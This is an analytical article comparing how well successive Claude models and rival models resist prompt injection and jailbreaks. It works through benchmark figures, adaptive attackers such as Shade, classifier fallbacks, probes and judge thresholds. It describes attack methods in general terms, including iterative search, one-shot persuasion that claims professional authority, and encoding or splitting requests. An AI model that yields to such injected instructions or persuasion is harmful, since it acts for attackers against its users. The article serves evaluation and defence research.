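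Both rates are about twice the 0.6% that Anthropic gives for Fable 5 at one attempt, and its card doesn't explain why. They may count every run equally, while the 0.6% counts every scenario equally. If so, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded more often in scenarios with more attacks, and the size of Fable 5.1's improvement would depend on the averaging method, from about sixfold by the main figures to roughly eighteenfold if every run counts equally.

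### Did any Claude model do worse than its predecessor?

Opus 4.6 is the one possible case of a release being less robust than its predecessor. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives it an attack success rate of about 18%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 14%, supposedly at a single attempt. These can hardly be single-attempt rates, because Opus 4.6 would then be more vulnerable at one attempt than Opus 4.5 was at a hundred. The figures come from a chart that also shows results for more attempts, and they are much more plausible as rates at a hundred.

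If so, Opus 4.6 scored about 18% and Opus 4.5 scored 16.5%. With 19 scenarios, each one accounts for about five percentage points, so the 1.5-point difference is less than a third of a scenario. This isn't good evidence that Opus 4.6 was worse, but it does suggest that Opus 4.6 wasn't much better on this test.

The improvement is clearer in later releases. The attack success rate at 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 on the July version of IPI, and from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on the September version. The proportional fall was larger for Fable 5.1, even though it is a point release.

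Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. In Anthropic's tests, it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection evaluation in its card, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to injection. It tied with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on IPI, according to *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site. Anthropic also warns in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, so a good benchmark result evidently doesn't rule out a step backwards elsewhere.

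Haiku, the smallest Claude model, has also improved but still trails the larger models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that, according to Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 is the most injection-resistant Haiku so far. It remained less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Haiku 4.5 had also been behind Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in the second contest, so Haiku's lower position has lasted from one generation to the next.

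Small score differences between Claude models don't mean much. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. In July, before the classifiers and fallback became part of the benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 2.6% and Fable 5 scored 2.8%. Because they share an underlying model, the 0.2-point difference is probably noise. Opus 5's 0.6-point lead over Mythos 5 is larger, but not large enough to justify choosing one over the other.

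Fable 5.1's score depends on very few successful attacks. Gray Swan ran about 7,100 attempts against it, and five succeeded, one of them on a request that Opus 4.8 answered. That is a success rate of 0.07% per attempt, and fifteen times that is about 1%, which matches the published rate at 15 attempts. Another five successes would have doubled the published rate and still left Fable 5.1 well ahead of Opus 5, but the benchmark is again close to the point where it can't distinguish between the best Claude models.

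### The order of the other developers

In July, the most robust model from a developer other than Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark, which attackers broke 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic reported 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Two other models in the GPT-5.6 release did much worse, Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. All four Claude models in the table had lower rates than any of these, and the rate for the oldest, Opus 4.8, was a third of Muse Spark's.

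In September, the best rival was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%. Most of the others scored between 24% and 53%. Google's score was lower than any rival's in July, even though two Claude models looked more than twice as vulnerable on the September version of the test as on the July version. Google had been in last place in the contest results published in March.

Anthropic kept first place through several changes of model. Its lead shrank in percentage points but grew slightly as a ratio. In July, Opus 5 was 14.5 points ahead of Muse Spark, a ratio of 8.3. In September, Fable 5.1 was 8.2 points ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash, a ratio of 9.2.

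Anthropic wrote in September that all the Claude models were "substantially more robust than other frontier models". This is clearly true of Fable 5.1, but less clearly of Fable 5, which scored 6.5% against 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The test has only 37 scenarios, so the gap of 2.7 points is equivalent to one scenario. If contestants had written one or two scenarios differently, the order of the two models could have been reversed.

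Customers who stayed on an older Claude model may already have lost their advantage. In July, Opus 4.8 scored 2.75 times as high as Opus 5. At the same ratio, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 13% in September, worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash. This estimate is rough because the new attacks may not have affected Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the same proportion. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than four months after Opus 4.8, so a developer can keep its lead even as a version customers still use falls behind.

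The OpenAI results suggest that a model's tier can matter much more than its version. The attack success rate was 0.8 points lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be noise. Within the GPT-5.6 release, Luna's rate was 24 points higher than Sol's. An official who approved "GPT-5.6" based on Sol's score would also be approving Luna, whose rate is more than double Sol's.

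The order of these tiers may not last either. A later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, came first in Gray Swan's November contest. The two tests are too different to measure how much Terra improved, but a customer who ruled out Terra models in July would have missed the one that came first in November.

### Are the attacks fair to every developer?

Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks and kept those that worked on many of the models in its contests. This makes sense if the aim is to test models that nobody has attacked yet, since an attack that exploits one model's peculiarity is of little use for testing others. Because of this selection, the benchmark's rates don't estimate how often an ordinary malicious email would succeed.

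A model that took part in the contests is at a disadvantage, because some of the attacks were written to exploit its weaknesses. In the re-run after the second contest, about 67 of the 2,679 attacks worked on Opus 4.5, and 44 of the 2,679 had already broken it in the contest. If all 44 worked again, they account for two-thirds of its failures, and it failed on only 0.9% of the other attacks, compared with 2.5% overall. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same calculation lowers the failure rate by less than a fifth. The disadvantage can therefore be proportionally much larger for a robust model, which fails on few attacks besides those written against it.

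Anthropic deals with this by leaving out models that contestants had targeted. In September, it dropped some older models for this reason, which let Gray Swan use nine more scenarios and about 670 more attacks. The policy is reasonable because comparing Opus 4.5, which contestants had targeted, with a newer Claude model they had never seen could have made the newer model's improvement look nearly three times as large as it was.

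The drawback is that older models keep dropping out of the series. Gray Swan runs contests regularly, so a successful model will probably become a target and then disappear from the table. Researchers can compare a model with its immediate successor, but they can't compare a developer's models over two years on the same scale. They could link successive versions of the test through the models that appear in both, as in the estimate for Opus 4.8 above, but each link adds error, and only two Claude models appear in both the July and September versions.

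Even with the models attacked in the contest left out, the comparison may still favor Claude. Only 44 of the attacks in the re-run, or 1.6%, came from breaking Opus 4.5, because contestants so rarely succeeded against it. If IPI has a similar mix, a new Claude model may face fewer attacks that worked on its predecessor than a new model from a developer whose earlier model was easier to break. The first contest showed that models from the same developer can be vulnerable to similar attacks, so this could make the newer rivals look worse than they would against an attacker who put equal effort into each model.

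This is more likely to exaggerate Anthropic's lead than to create it. Attacks that break Opus 4.5 often work on other models too, so adding more of them would also have raised the rivals' scores. Selecting attacks that transfer well should also remove many that depend on one developer's quirks. Only a test with equal numbers of attacks developed against each family would show how much of the ninefold gap between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash remains.

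Developers may also have trained on some of the attacks in IPI, because Gray Swan shares contest attacks with them. A falling rate could therefore partly reflect better preparation for contest attacks rather than greater resistance to new ones. Anthropic warns in the Fable 5.1 card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Every developer that received attacks could have trained on them, so this doesn't obviously favour Anthropic in the ranking.

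### Who runs the test, and under what conditions

The objection that Anthropic publishes a table it leads has some merit. Gray Swan runs the benchmark, but Anthropic is one of its customers and decides what appears in the system cards. Anthropic has also changed its reporting several times. With Opus 4.6 it stopped reporting direct injection, with Opus 5 it changed the benchmark and the number of attempts, and with Fable 5.1 it changed the attacks, the list of models and the safeguards. It has given reasons for dropping direct injection, retiring ART and making the September changes, and they are mostly good. Still, such frequent changes would make it easier for a developer to hide a bad result.

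Some of Anthropic's rivals helped with the research behind the benchmark. The paper on the second contest, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has eleven authors from Meta, three from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and none from Google. Meta and OpenAI had little reason to help design a contest rigged against them, but their involvement doesn't mean they approved the later selection of attacks or Anthropic's presentation of the results.

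The test conditions probably favour the rivals. Gray Swan tested Claude without Anthropic's injection-specific safeguards, although Anthropic's classifiers for other kinds of misuse were on. Anthropic understands that the other models were tested through their public endpoints (the connections that ordinary developers use), which may include additional safeguards. If they do, Anthropic's lead would be larger under equal conditions. Otherwise, the comparison is closer to one between models without safeguards. Anthropic doesn't appear to know which rivals had additional safeguards.

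A model's overall score depends heavily on the mix of surfaces tested. Fable 5.1's rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. Its overall rate was 1.0%, which implies that only about a fifth of the scenarios involved computer use. If half of them had, the overall rate would have been about 2%. Pogorelec notes that most of Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability was also in computer use. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 was not tested on the computer-use scenarios, so its overall score is not comparable with the others. For a company whose agent will click through web forms, a figure closer to 4% than to 1% is therefore more relevant for Fable 5.1, even before considering attackers who adapt to the model.

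## Coding, computer and browser tests of the same Claude models

Anthropic also tests each surface separately, using attacks developed for the scenarios in that test. Its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 reports coding, computer-use and browser results for Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. The order of the four models changes from one test to the next. Most of the reasons why rankings of rival companies disagree can't explain this, because all four models come from one developer.

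In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker is Gray Swan's Shade, a set of AI agents that try an injection, observe the target's response and revise the injection. Gray Swan combines this search with ideas from people and with reinforcement learning, which makes the agents more likely to repeat what worked. It trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against the newest ones without further training. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario, or 8,000 per model across the 40 coding scenarios and 2,800 across the 14 computer-use scenarios.

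Real attackers rarely have these advantages. They don't know exactly how their victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts may give them away. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often attacks succeed in practice.

Anthropic built the browser test itself. Professional red-teamers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic replayed them on the newer models in 110 web environments, with ten attempts in each. So the test is closer to a static one than an adaptive one.

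The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on. It excludes the effect of injection probes, a safeguard that inspects what an agent's tools return, such as a web page or file, before the model acts on it.

| Test, without probes | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older version of Shade | 0.30% | 2.68% | 9.26% | 9.70% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 19.47% | 90.93% | 56.87% | 86.87% |
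| Computer use | 2.25% | 0.18% | 0.07% | 2.50% |
| Browser | 0.28% | 2.09% | 2.64% | 6.04% |

Sonnet 5, a mid-tier model, is the most robust in three of the four tests and second to last in the fourth, computer use. But on the July version of the contest benchmark, it had the highest attack success rate of the five Claude models with published results (5.9% within 15 attempts). Opus 5 is second in three of these four tests and last in the other.

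Kendall's tau measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models, based here on the six pairs that four models form. The older coding test and the browser test put all six pairs in the same order, so their tau is 1. Between the two coding tests, Opus 5 changes places with both Fable models while the other four pairs keep their order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 1/3. The browser test therefore also has a tau of 1/3 with the stronger coding test. The computer-use test agrees with each of the other tests on three pairs and disagrees on three, so its tau with each is 0, and knowing its order would not have helped anyone guess the coding order, or the reverse.

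Some of the computer-use gaps are small. Two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, a difference Anthropic treats as noise. Opus 5 does better if we count scenarios instead of attempts, because all five successful attacks on it were in one scenario, while the two on Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 are also close, at roughly 63 and 70 successful attacks. If we count both close pairs as ties, computer use agrees with the older coding test on two pairs and disagrees on two, so tau stays at 0.

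The disagreement between the two coding tests is harder to dismiss, because they use the same scenarios, models and number of attempts, and differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and it broke Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and the model fell from second place to last. A buyer who chose Opus 5 over Fable 5 for its resistance to the older attacker would have had no advantage against the newer one. Anthropic plans to make the stronger attacker its main coding test, so later coding results won't be comparable with the older series either.

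### Which model a score describes

The Fable rows in the coding tests mostly measure an older model, usually Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable's place when Anthropic's cyber or biology classifiers flag a request. In September, Anthropic left this fallback on during the surface tests for the first time.

Many injected instructions in the coding scenarios look like cyberattacks, so the classifiers flagged nearly everything. In the older coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. It answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the Fable 5.1 requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

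In July, before the fallback became part of the test, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 0.45% for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, and 0.56% for Opus 5. In September, with the fallback, the rates were 9.70% for Fable 5 and 2.68% for Opus 5. Sonnet 5, which has no fallback in this test, scored about 0.3% both times, with successful attacks in 7 of 40 scenarios. Since its score didn't move, a harder test is unlikely to explain the other models' increases. Without the fallback, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were within 0.3 percentage points of each other, so most of Sonnet 5's lead in September exists because Anthropic doesn't hand its requests to a weaker model.

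No attack succeeded in the 369 requests to Fable 5.1. If it had been as vulnerable as the fallback, about 36 would have worked, so it clearly did better on the requests it received. But this evidence is weakened because the classifiers had already removed the requests that looked most like attacks, and the rest may have been easier to resist.

The stronger attacker provides a larger sample. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and no attack succeeded on any of them. The rest, about 64% of the total, went to Opus 4.8, which must have failed on about 89% of them to produce the overall attack success rate of 56.87%. Opus 5 had appeared almost immune to Shade in July, but in this test some attacks succeeded against the model itself. Anthropic doesn't give Opus 5's fallback share for this test. If it was 57% again, about 79% of the attacks on Opus 5 itself must have worked to produce the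 total of 90.93%, even if every attack on the fallback worked.

The fallback also affects the browser results. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the attack attempts on Fable 5.1, or about 121 of 1,100, and 20 of those succeeded (roughly 17%). Opus 5, which takes over when the biology classifier flags something, faced about 55 attempts, of which one succeeded. That leaves eight successes in the roughly 924 attempts without a fallback, a rate of 0.9%. This is a third of Fable 5.1's official rate and less than half of Opus 5's, although Opus 5's figure may also include fallbacks. Opus 4.8 may be weaker partly because it is closely related to Opus 4.7, the model on which the red-teamers developed the attacks.

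*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), argues that customers get a composite of model, classifier and fallback, and that the safety mechanism is its weakest part. The coding figures support this for Fable 5.1, but it doesn't hold on every surface. In computer use, only 10% of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8, and one of the two successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. (paddo attributes 20 successes against Opus 4.8 to the computer-use test, but they are from the browser test.) On the contest benchmark, the fallback made almost no difference.

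In its July card, Anthropic argued that Opus 5 with the less robust Opus 4.8 as a fallback was safer overall than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and so could do less damage. This is a good argument when the danger is a user who wants help with a cyberattack. It is less convincing for injection, where the harm may be a deleted folder or a forwarded email, because Opus 4.8 is capable enough to do either.

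Whether 9.26% is the right figure for Fable 5.1 depends on how a customer uses the model. A security company whose code constantly triggers the classifiers will mostly get answers from Opus 4.8, so the figure describes its product reasonably well. The figure is less relevant to a customer whose agent fills in web forms, because it mostly describes Opus 4.8, which answered only about a tenth of the computer-use requests. It is also nearly useless for finding out whether training made Fable 5.1 more robust than Fable 5, because both scores in the older coding test mainly measure Opus 4.8.

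So a Fable score can change even if Fable itself doesn't. Anthropic could replace Opus 4.8 with a more robust fallback, or adjust the classifiers to flag fewer requests. It has already done some of this. According to paddo, Anthropic counted 60% fewer false alarms from the cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1. Much of the fall from 86.87% to 56.87% against the stronger attacker is also due to the fallback, so it doesn't only reflect progress between the two versions.

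### Probes and the order of models

Adding the probes changes the order again in only one of the Shade tests. For the browser, Anthropic used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test, with safeguards | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older version of Shade | 0.09% | 0.39% | 2.05% | 2.42% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 15.76% | 18.21% | 12.80% | 34.09% |
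| Computer use | 1.46% | 0.18% | 0.07% | 1.93% |
| Browser, with auto mode | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |

With the probes switched on, Fable 5.1 moves from second place to first against the stronger coding attacker, and Opus 5 moves from last to third. Kendall's tau between the rankings with and without probes is only 1/3, the same as between the two coding attackers, so switching on this safeguard changed the ranking as much as replacing the attacker did.

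The reason is that the probes help some models far more than others. They stopped about 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but only 19% of those against Sonnet 5. It seems more likely that the probes just don't work as well with Sonnet 5 than that Sonnet 5 resists the obvious injections by itself and leaves only the well-disguised ones for the probes. Without thinking, Sonnet 5 fell for twice as many attacks, yet the probes stopped an even smaller share of them (7%). Anthropic doesn't discuss why the probes help Sonnet 5 so little.

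The probes also help less against an attacker who keeps trying than they appear to in the table. With or without them, the stronger version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in every coding scenario. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38 of 40 scenarios without probes and 36 with them. The probes mostly increased the number of attempts needed.

With the safeguards on, the browser test shows almost no difference between the models. Three are tied at zero, and the only successful attack on Fable 5 came after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs the probes, so the unprotected rates in the first table don't apply to its users. As VentureBeat warned buyers, a company that builds an agent through the programming interface doesn't get these safeguards. The choice between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 for a browser agent may therefore matter a lot to that company and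 hardly at all to a Cowork user.

### The runs that were thinking after all

The September card also corrects an error in the earlier ones. Anthropic had published separate results for its Claude 5 models with and without thinking. Gray Swan then discovered that the runs labelled "without thinking" had used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason. Anthropic had changed its API's default so that thinking was on unless a tester turned it off, and Gray Swan hadn't done so.

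The correction greatly changes Opus 5's computer-use results. The attack success rates published in July were 0.54% with thinking and 0.39% without, so thinking appeared not to matter. The corrected rates are 0.18% and 3.57%, a twentyfold difference. The correction also raised the number of broken scenarios without thinking from one to four.

The correction also shrinks Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 6.21% in computer use without thinking, which the error didn't affect because Opus 4.8 isn't a Claude 5 model. Opus 5 looked about sixteen times as robust in this mode in the July card, but with the corrected rate the improvement is less than twofold. The fallback was also on in September, but it is unlikely to explain much of the change, since Opus 5's rate with thinking fell between the two cards.

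Sonnet 5's results changed less. The correction lowered its published rate without thinking from 6.04% to 4.86%, while its rate with thinking was 2.25% in both cards. If the July run used thinking, 6.04% is surprisingly far from 2.25%. Adaptive thinking may protect Sonnet 5 less than the setting used in the other run, or the result may vary a lot in a test with 14 scenarios. Without thinking, Opus 5 still ranks ahead of Sonnet 5, but its rate is now about three-quarters of Sonnet 5's, up from a fifteenth before the correction.

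Thinking doesn't reliably protect a model. Against the stronger coding attacker, it cut the attack success rate from 40.30% to 19.47% for Sonnet 5 but raised it from 84.94% to 90.93% for Opus 5. In the July browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking and 17.8% without. A ranking therefore needs to specify whether thinking was on, as well as the surface tested. For several months, the published thinking setting was wrong.

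### Browser results from one card to the next

The browser test has the most dramatic history, and it's easy to misread. The table lists results without safeguards from four cards of 2026.

| Card | Environments | What the rate counts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 148 | Environments broken | Opus 4.6 80.41%, Sonnet 4.6 55.41%, Mythos Preview 0.68% |
| Opus 4.8, May | 129 | Attempts | Sonnet 4.6 50.7%, Opus 4.8 31.5%, Mythos Preview 5.9% |
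| Opus 5, July | 129 | Attempts | Opus 4.8 31.5%, Mythos 5 29.7%, Opus 5 3.70%, Sonnet 5 0.93% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 110 | Attempts, with fallback on | Fable 5 6.04%, Fable 5.1 2.64%, Opus 5 2.09%, Sonnet 5 0.28% |

The April figures, from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, aren't comparable with the later ones. Mythos Preview's attack success rate rose from 0.68% in April to 5.9% in May, although the model was the same. The April rate counts environments and the May rate counts attempts, which hides part of the difference. In May there were ten attempts per environment, so 5.9% of 1,290 attempts is about 76 successful attacks, which must have involved at least eight of the 129 environments. In April, attacks succeeded in only one of 148. The May test was much harder for this model, so the rise isn't evidence that the model declined.

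Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 runs into the same problem. In the February card for Opus 4.6, attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 16.20% of scenarios, while the April figure for Opus 4.6 was 80.41%. No whole number of environments out of 148 gives 16.20%, so the two tests counted different things, and the large gap between the figures doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 was better or worse than Opus 4.5.

The drop from Opus 4.6's 80.41% to Opus 4.8's 31.5% also mixes the two units. Counted by environment, Opus 4.8's rate was 62.8% (81 of 129). That is still lower than Opus 4.6's rate, and the test was harder for at least one model, so Opus 4.8 was probably an improvement, though by an unknown amount.

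The May and July results, however, do seem to be comparable. Both cards have 129 environments, ten attempts in each and the same unit, and Opus 4.8 has the same unprotected rate in both. This allows a comparison of three model lines with their successors:

| Model line | Rate in May card | Rate of successor in July card |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos (Preview, then 5) | 5.9% | 29.7% |
| Opus (4.8, then 5) | 31.5% | 3.70% |
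| Sonnet (4.6, then 5) | 50.7% | 0.93% |

The robustness order of the three model lines reversed completely in one generation (tau = −1). With only three lines, this would happen by chance one time in six, so the reversal alone doesn't establish a pattern. But the individual changes are too large to be luck. Sonnet and Opus improved greatly, and Mythos 5 was about five times as vulnerable as Mythos Preview.

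In May, VentureBeat described the raw rate as dropping "with each generation", from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8. Those two models belong to different tiers, so this isn't a generational comparison. The third model in the list, Mythos Preview, had by far the best result, though it was seven weeks older than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic changed the environments again for the September test, and the new set was probably easier. Opus 5's rate fell from 3.70% to 2.09% and Sonnet 5's from 0.93% to 0.28%, although neither model had changed. The drop from Mythos 5's 29.7% to Fable 5's 6.04% is larger, and these two share an underlying model, but they also differ in the fallback. None of these drops should count as an improvement. The drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is a fairer comparison because both were run on the September test, although the fallback affected both.

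### Regressions and headlines

Mythos 5's poor browser result is relevant to a criticism from researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, without testing the models. The researchers found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective against injection than before, and that Anthropic reported this and other regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They consider this the clearest case of the card making the model look better than the evidence supports.

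In the card's summary, Anthropic described Mythos 5's resistance to attacks on agents as "broadly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. It added that Mythos 5 scored between those two in coding and computer use, and had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figures support this. In computer use, attack success rates were 0.43% for Mythos Preview, 0.82% for Mythos 5 and 7.14% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was therefore less robust than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in both coding and computer use, but the summary leaves readers to infer this. In the browser test, "comparable" is accurate for Opus 4.8 but badly wrong for Mythos Preview.

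The benchmark record is also less impressive than it sounds, because Mythos 5 had little room to improve on Mythos Preview. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card's appendix, reports that attackers broke that model within a hundred attempts in only 4.8% of scenarios, or 6.1% with thinking. Either figure is about one of the 19 scenarios. The loss on the browser test was far larger than any gain possible here.

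Simula's criticism is therefore fair for Mythos 5, but Anthropic doesn't always present regressions this way. VentureBeat notes that when Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding, Anthropic said so in the card. Anthropic likewise put its warning about malicious instructions straight after the good injection results in the summary of the Opus 5.5 card. The Fable 5.1 card is a mixed case. Anthropic accurately calls Fable 5.1 its "most robust Fable-class model to date", but the qualifier "Fable-class" matters, since Sonnet 5 had lower rates in three of the four tests without probes. The card's tables and the text beneath them show this clearly.

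Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem industry-wide. OpenAI's robustness score for attacks through connectors fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about eighteenfold. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI did not call the drop a regression.

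The researchers' other complaint, that outsiders can't reproduce many of Anthropic's strongest results, also applies to the browser test. Anthropic owns the environments and chooses which older models to include. Its July table lists Mythos 5's 29.7% next to Opus 5's 3.70%, which makes Opus 5 look good. The table no longer includes Mythos Preview's 5.9%, so someone who read only that card couldn't tell that Mythos had got worse.

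## Jailbreak tests repeated on successive versions

Most of the repeated tests so far concern prompt injection, and Anthropic published nearly all of them. Outsiders can study jailbreaks more easily, because anyone with access to a model can send it harmful requests and read the answers. Several research groups have run the same jailbreak tests on successive versions of a model.

The most detailed comparison is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which has no affiliation with Anthropic. Franco tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from fraud to child safety.

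### From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1

An open-weight model (one that anyone can download), with its refusals removed, wrote all the attacks on the three Claude models, using two methods. In adaptive search, it wrote several versions of a request, received the replies, and rewrote the most promising versions for up to three rounds. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrote the request once, for example by claiming professional authority, without receiving the reply.

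During the attacks, an automated scorer flagged replies that looked harmful. Five judge models, made by OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, then reviewed them. An attack counted as a success only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
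| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5 failed about half as often as Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, failed three times as often as Fable 5. The Fable line therefore went from failing less often than Opus 4.8 to failing more often after a single point release.

Search attacks succeeded nearly as many times against Opus 4.8 (667) as against Fable 5.1 (685). Persuasion attacks succeeded 235 times against Opus 4.8 and 597 times against Fable 5.1, a difference that accounts for 362 of the 380 extra successes against the newer model.

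Franco also tried fixed disguises on the two older models, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces. These worked 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, out of 46,956 attempts on each model. A benchmark of such disguises would show a success rate near zero for both models and would not detect a weakness to persuasion.

### The weak points moved

The models also failed on different subjects. The table combines both attacks, for four of the ten categories.

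| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Both Fable models resisted malware requests better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three on fraud. The differences are even larger in narrower subcategories. Attacks asking for help with psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. Attacks asking for software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never succeeded against either Fable model. Fable 5 had the best overall result but was the worst of the three on misinformation, where 21.7% of attacks succeeded.

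In the child-safety tests, the attack success rate under search fell from 10.2% for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, while the rate under persuasion rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. These changes nearly offset each other, so the total number of successful attacks barely moved, from 77 to 75. Testing with only one of the two methods would have shown either a large improvement or a large decline in robustness.

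### Requests that got no answer

Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the prompts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will have a low attack success rate even if it is easy to jailbreak when it does answer. Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only non-empty replies.

| Attack, non-empty replies only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
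|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under search, the adjustment shrinks Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 from 3.5 percentage points to 0.4, and its lead over Fable 5.1 from 3.7 to 2.3. In the limitations, Franco describes the adjusted gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as "exactly zero", but that doesn't match the study's own table. With thousands of replies per model, a 2.3-point gap is also too large to be sampling luck. Under persuasion, the adjustment makes little difference. Fable 5.1 fails about 14 times as often as Fable 5 after it, compared with 18 times before.

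The original rates are better for estimating how much harmful material gets out, because an empty reply gives an attacker nothing. The adjusted rates are more useful for testing whether a model resists the attacks it engages with, but they don't compare the models on the same prompts. If Fable 5 returned nothing to the most blatant requests, it answered a harder set of attacks than Opus 4.8 did, and the adjustment makes it look weaker than it is.

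Anthropic's classifiers, which pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, may have caused some of the empty replies. Testers differ in how they handle this fallback. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of capability scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 was probably off in Franco's test. Under search, Opus 4.8 failed on 11.4% of the cybersecurity requests and Fable 5 on only 0.6%. The two rates should have been much closer if Opus 4.8 had been answering the flagged requests. But only about 9% of the requests are about cybersecurity, and biology, the classifiers' other main subject, isn't one of the ten categories. So the classifiers can't explain most of the empty replies unless they also flagged many requests on other subjects.

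### Lenient and strict judging

The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges have to agree.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule. Opus 4.8 is the least robust when one or two judges are enough to count an attempt as successful, and Fable 5.1 is the least robust under the stricter rules. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are nearly tied under the two lenient rules, where the gaps of 0.5 and 0.2 points could be due to chance with 15,652 attempts per model.

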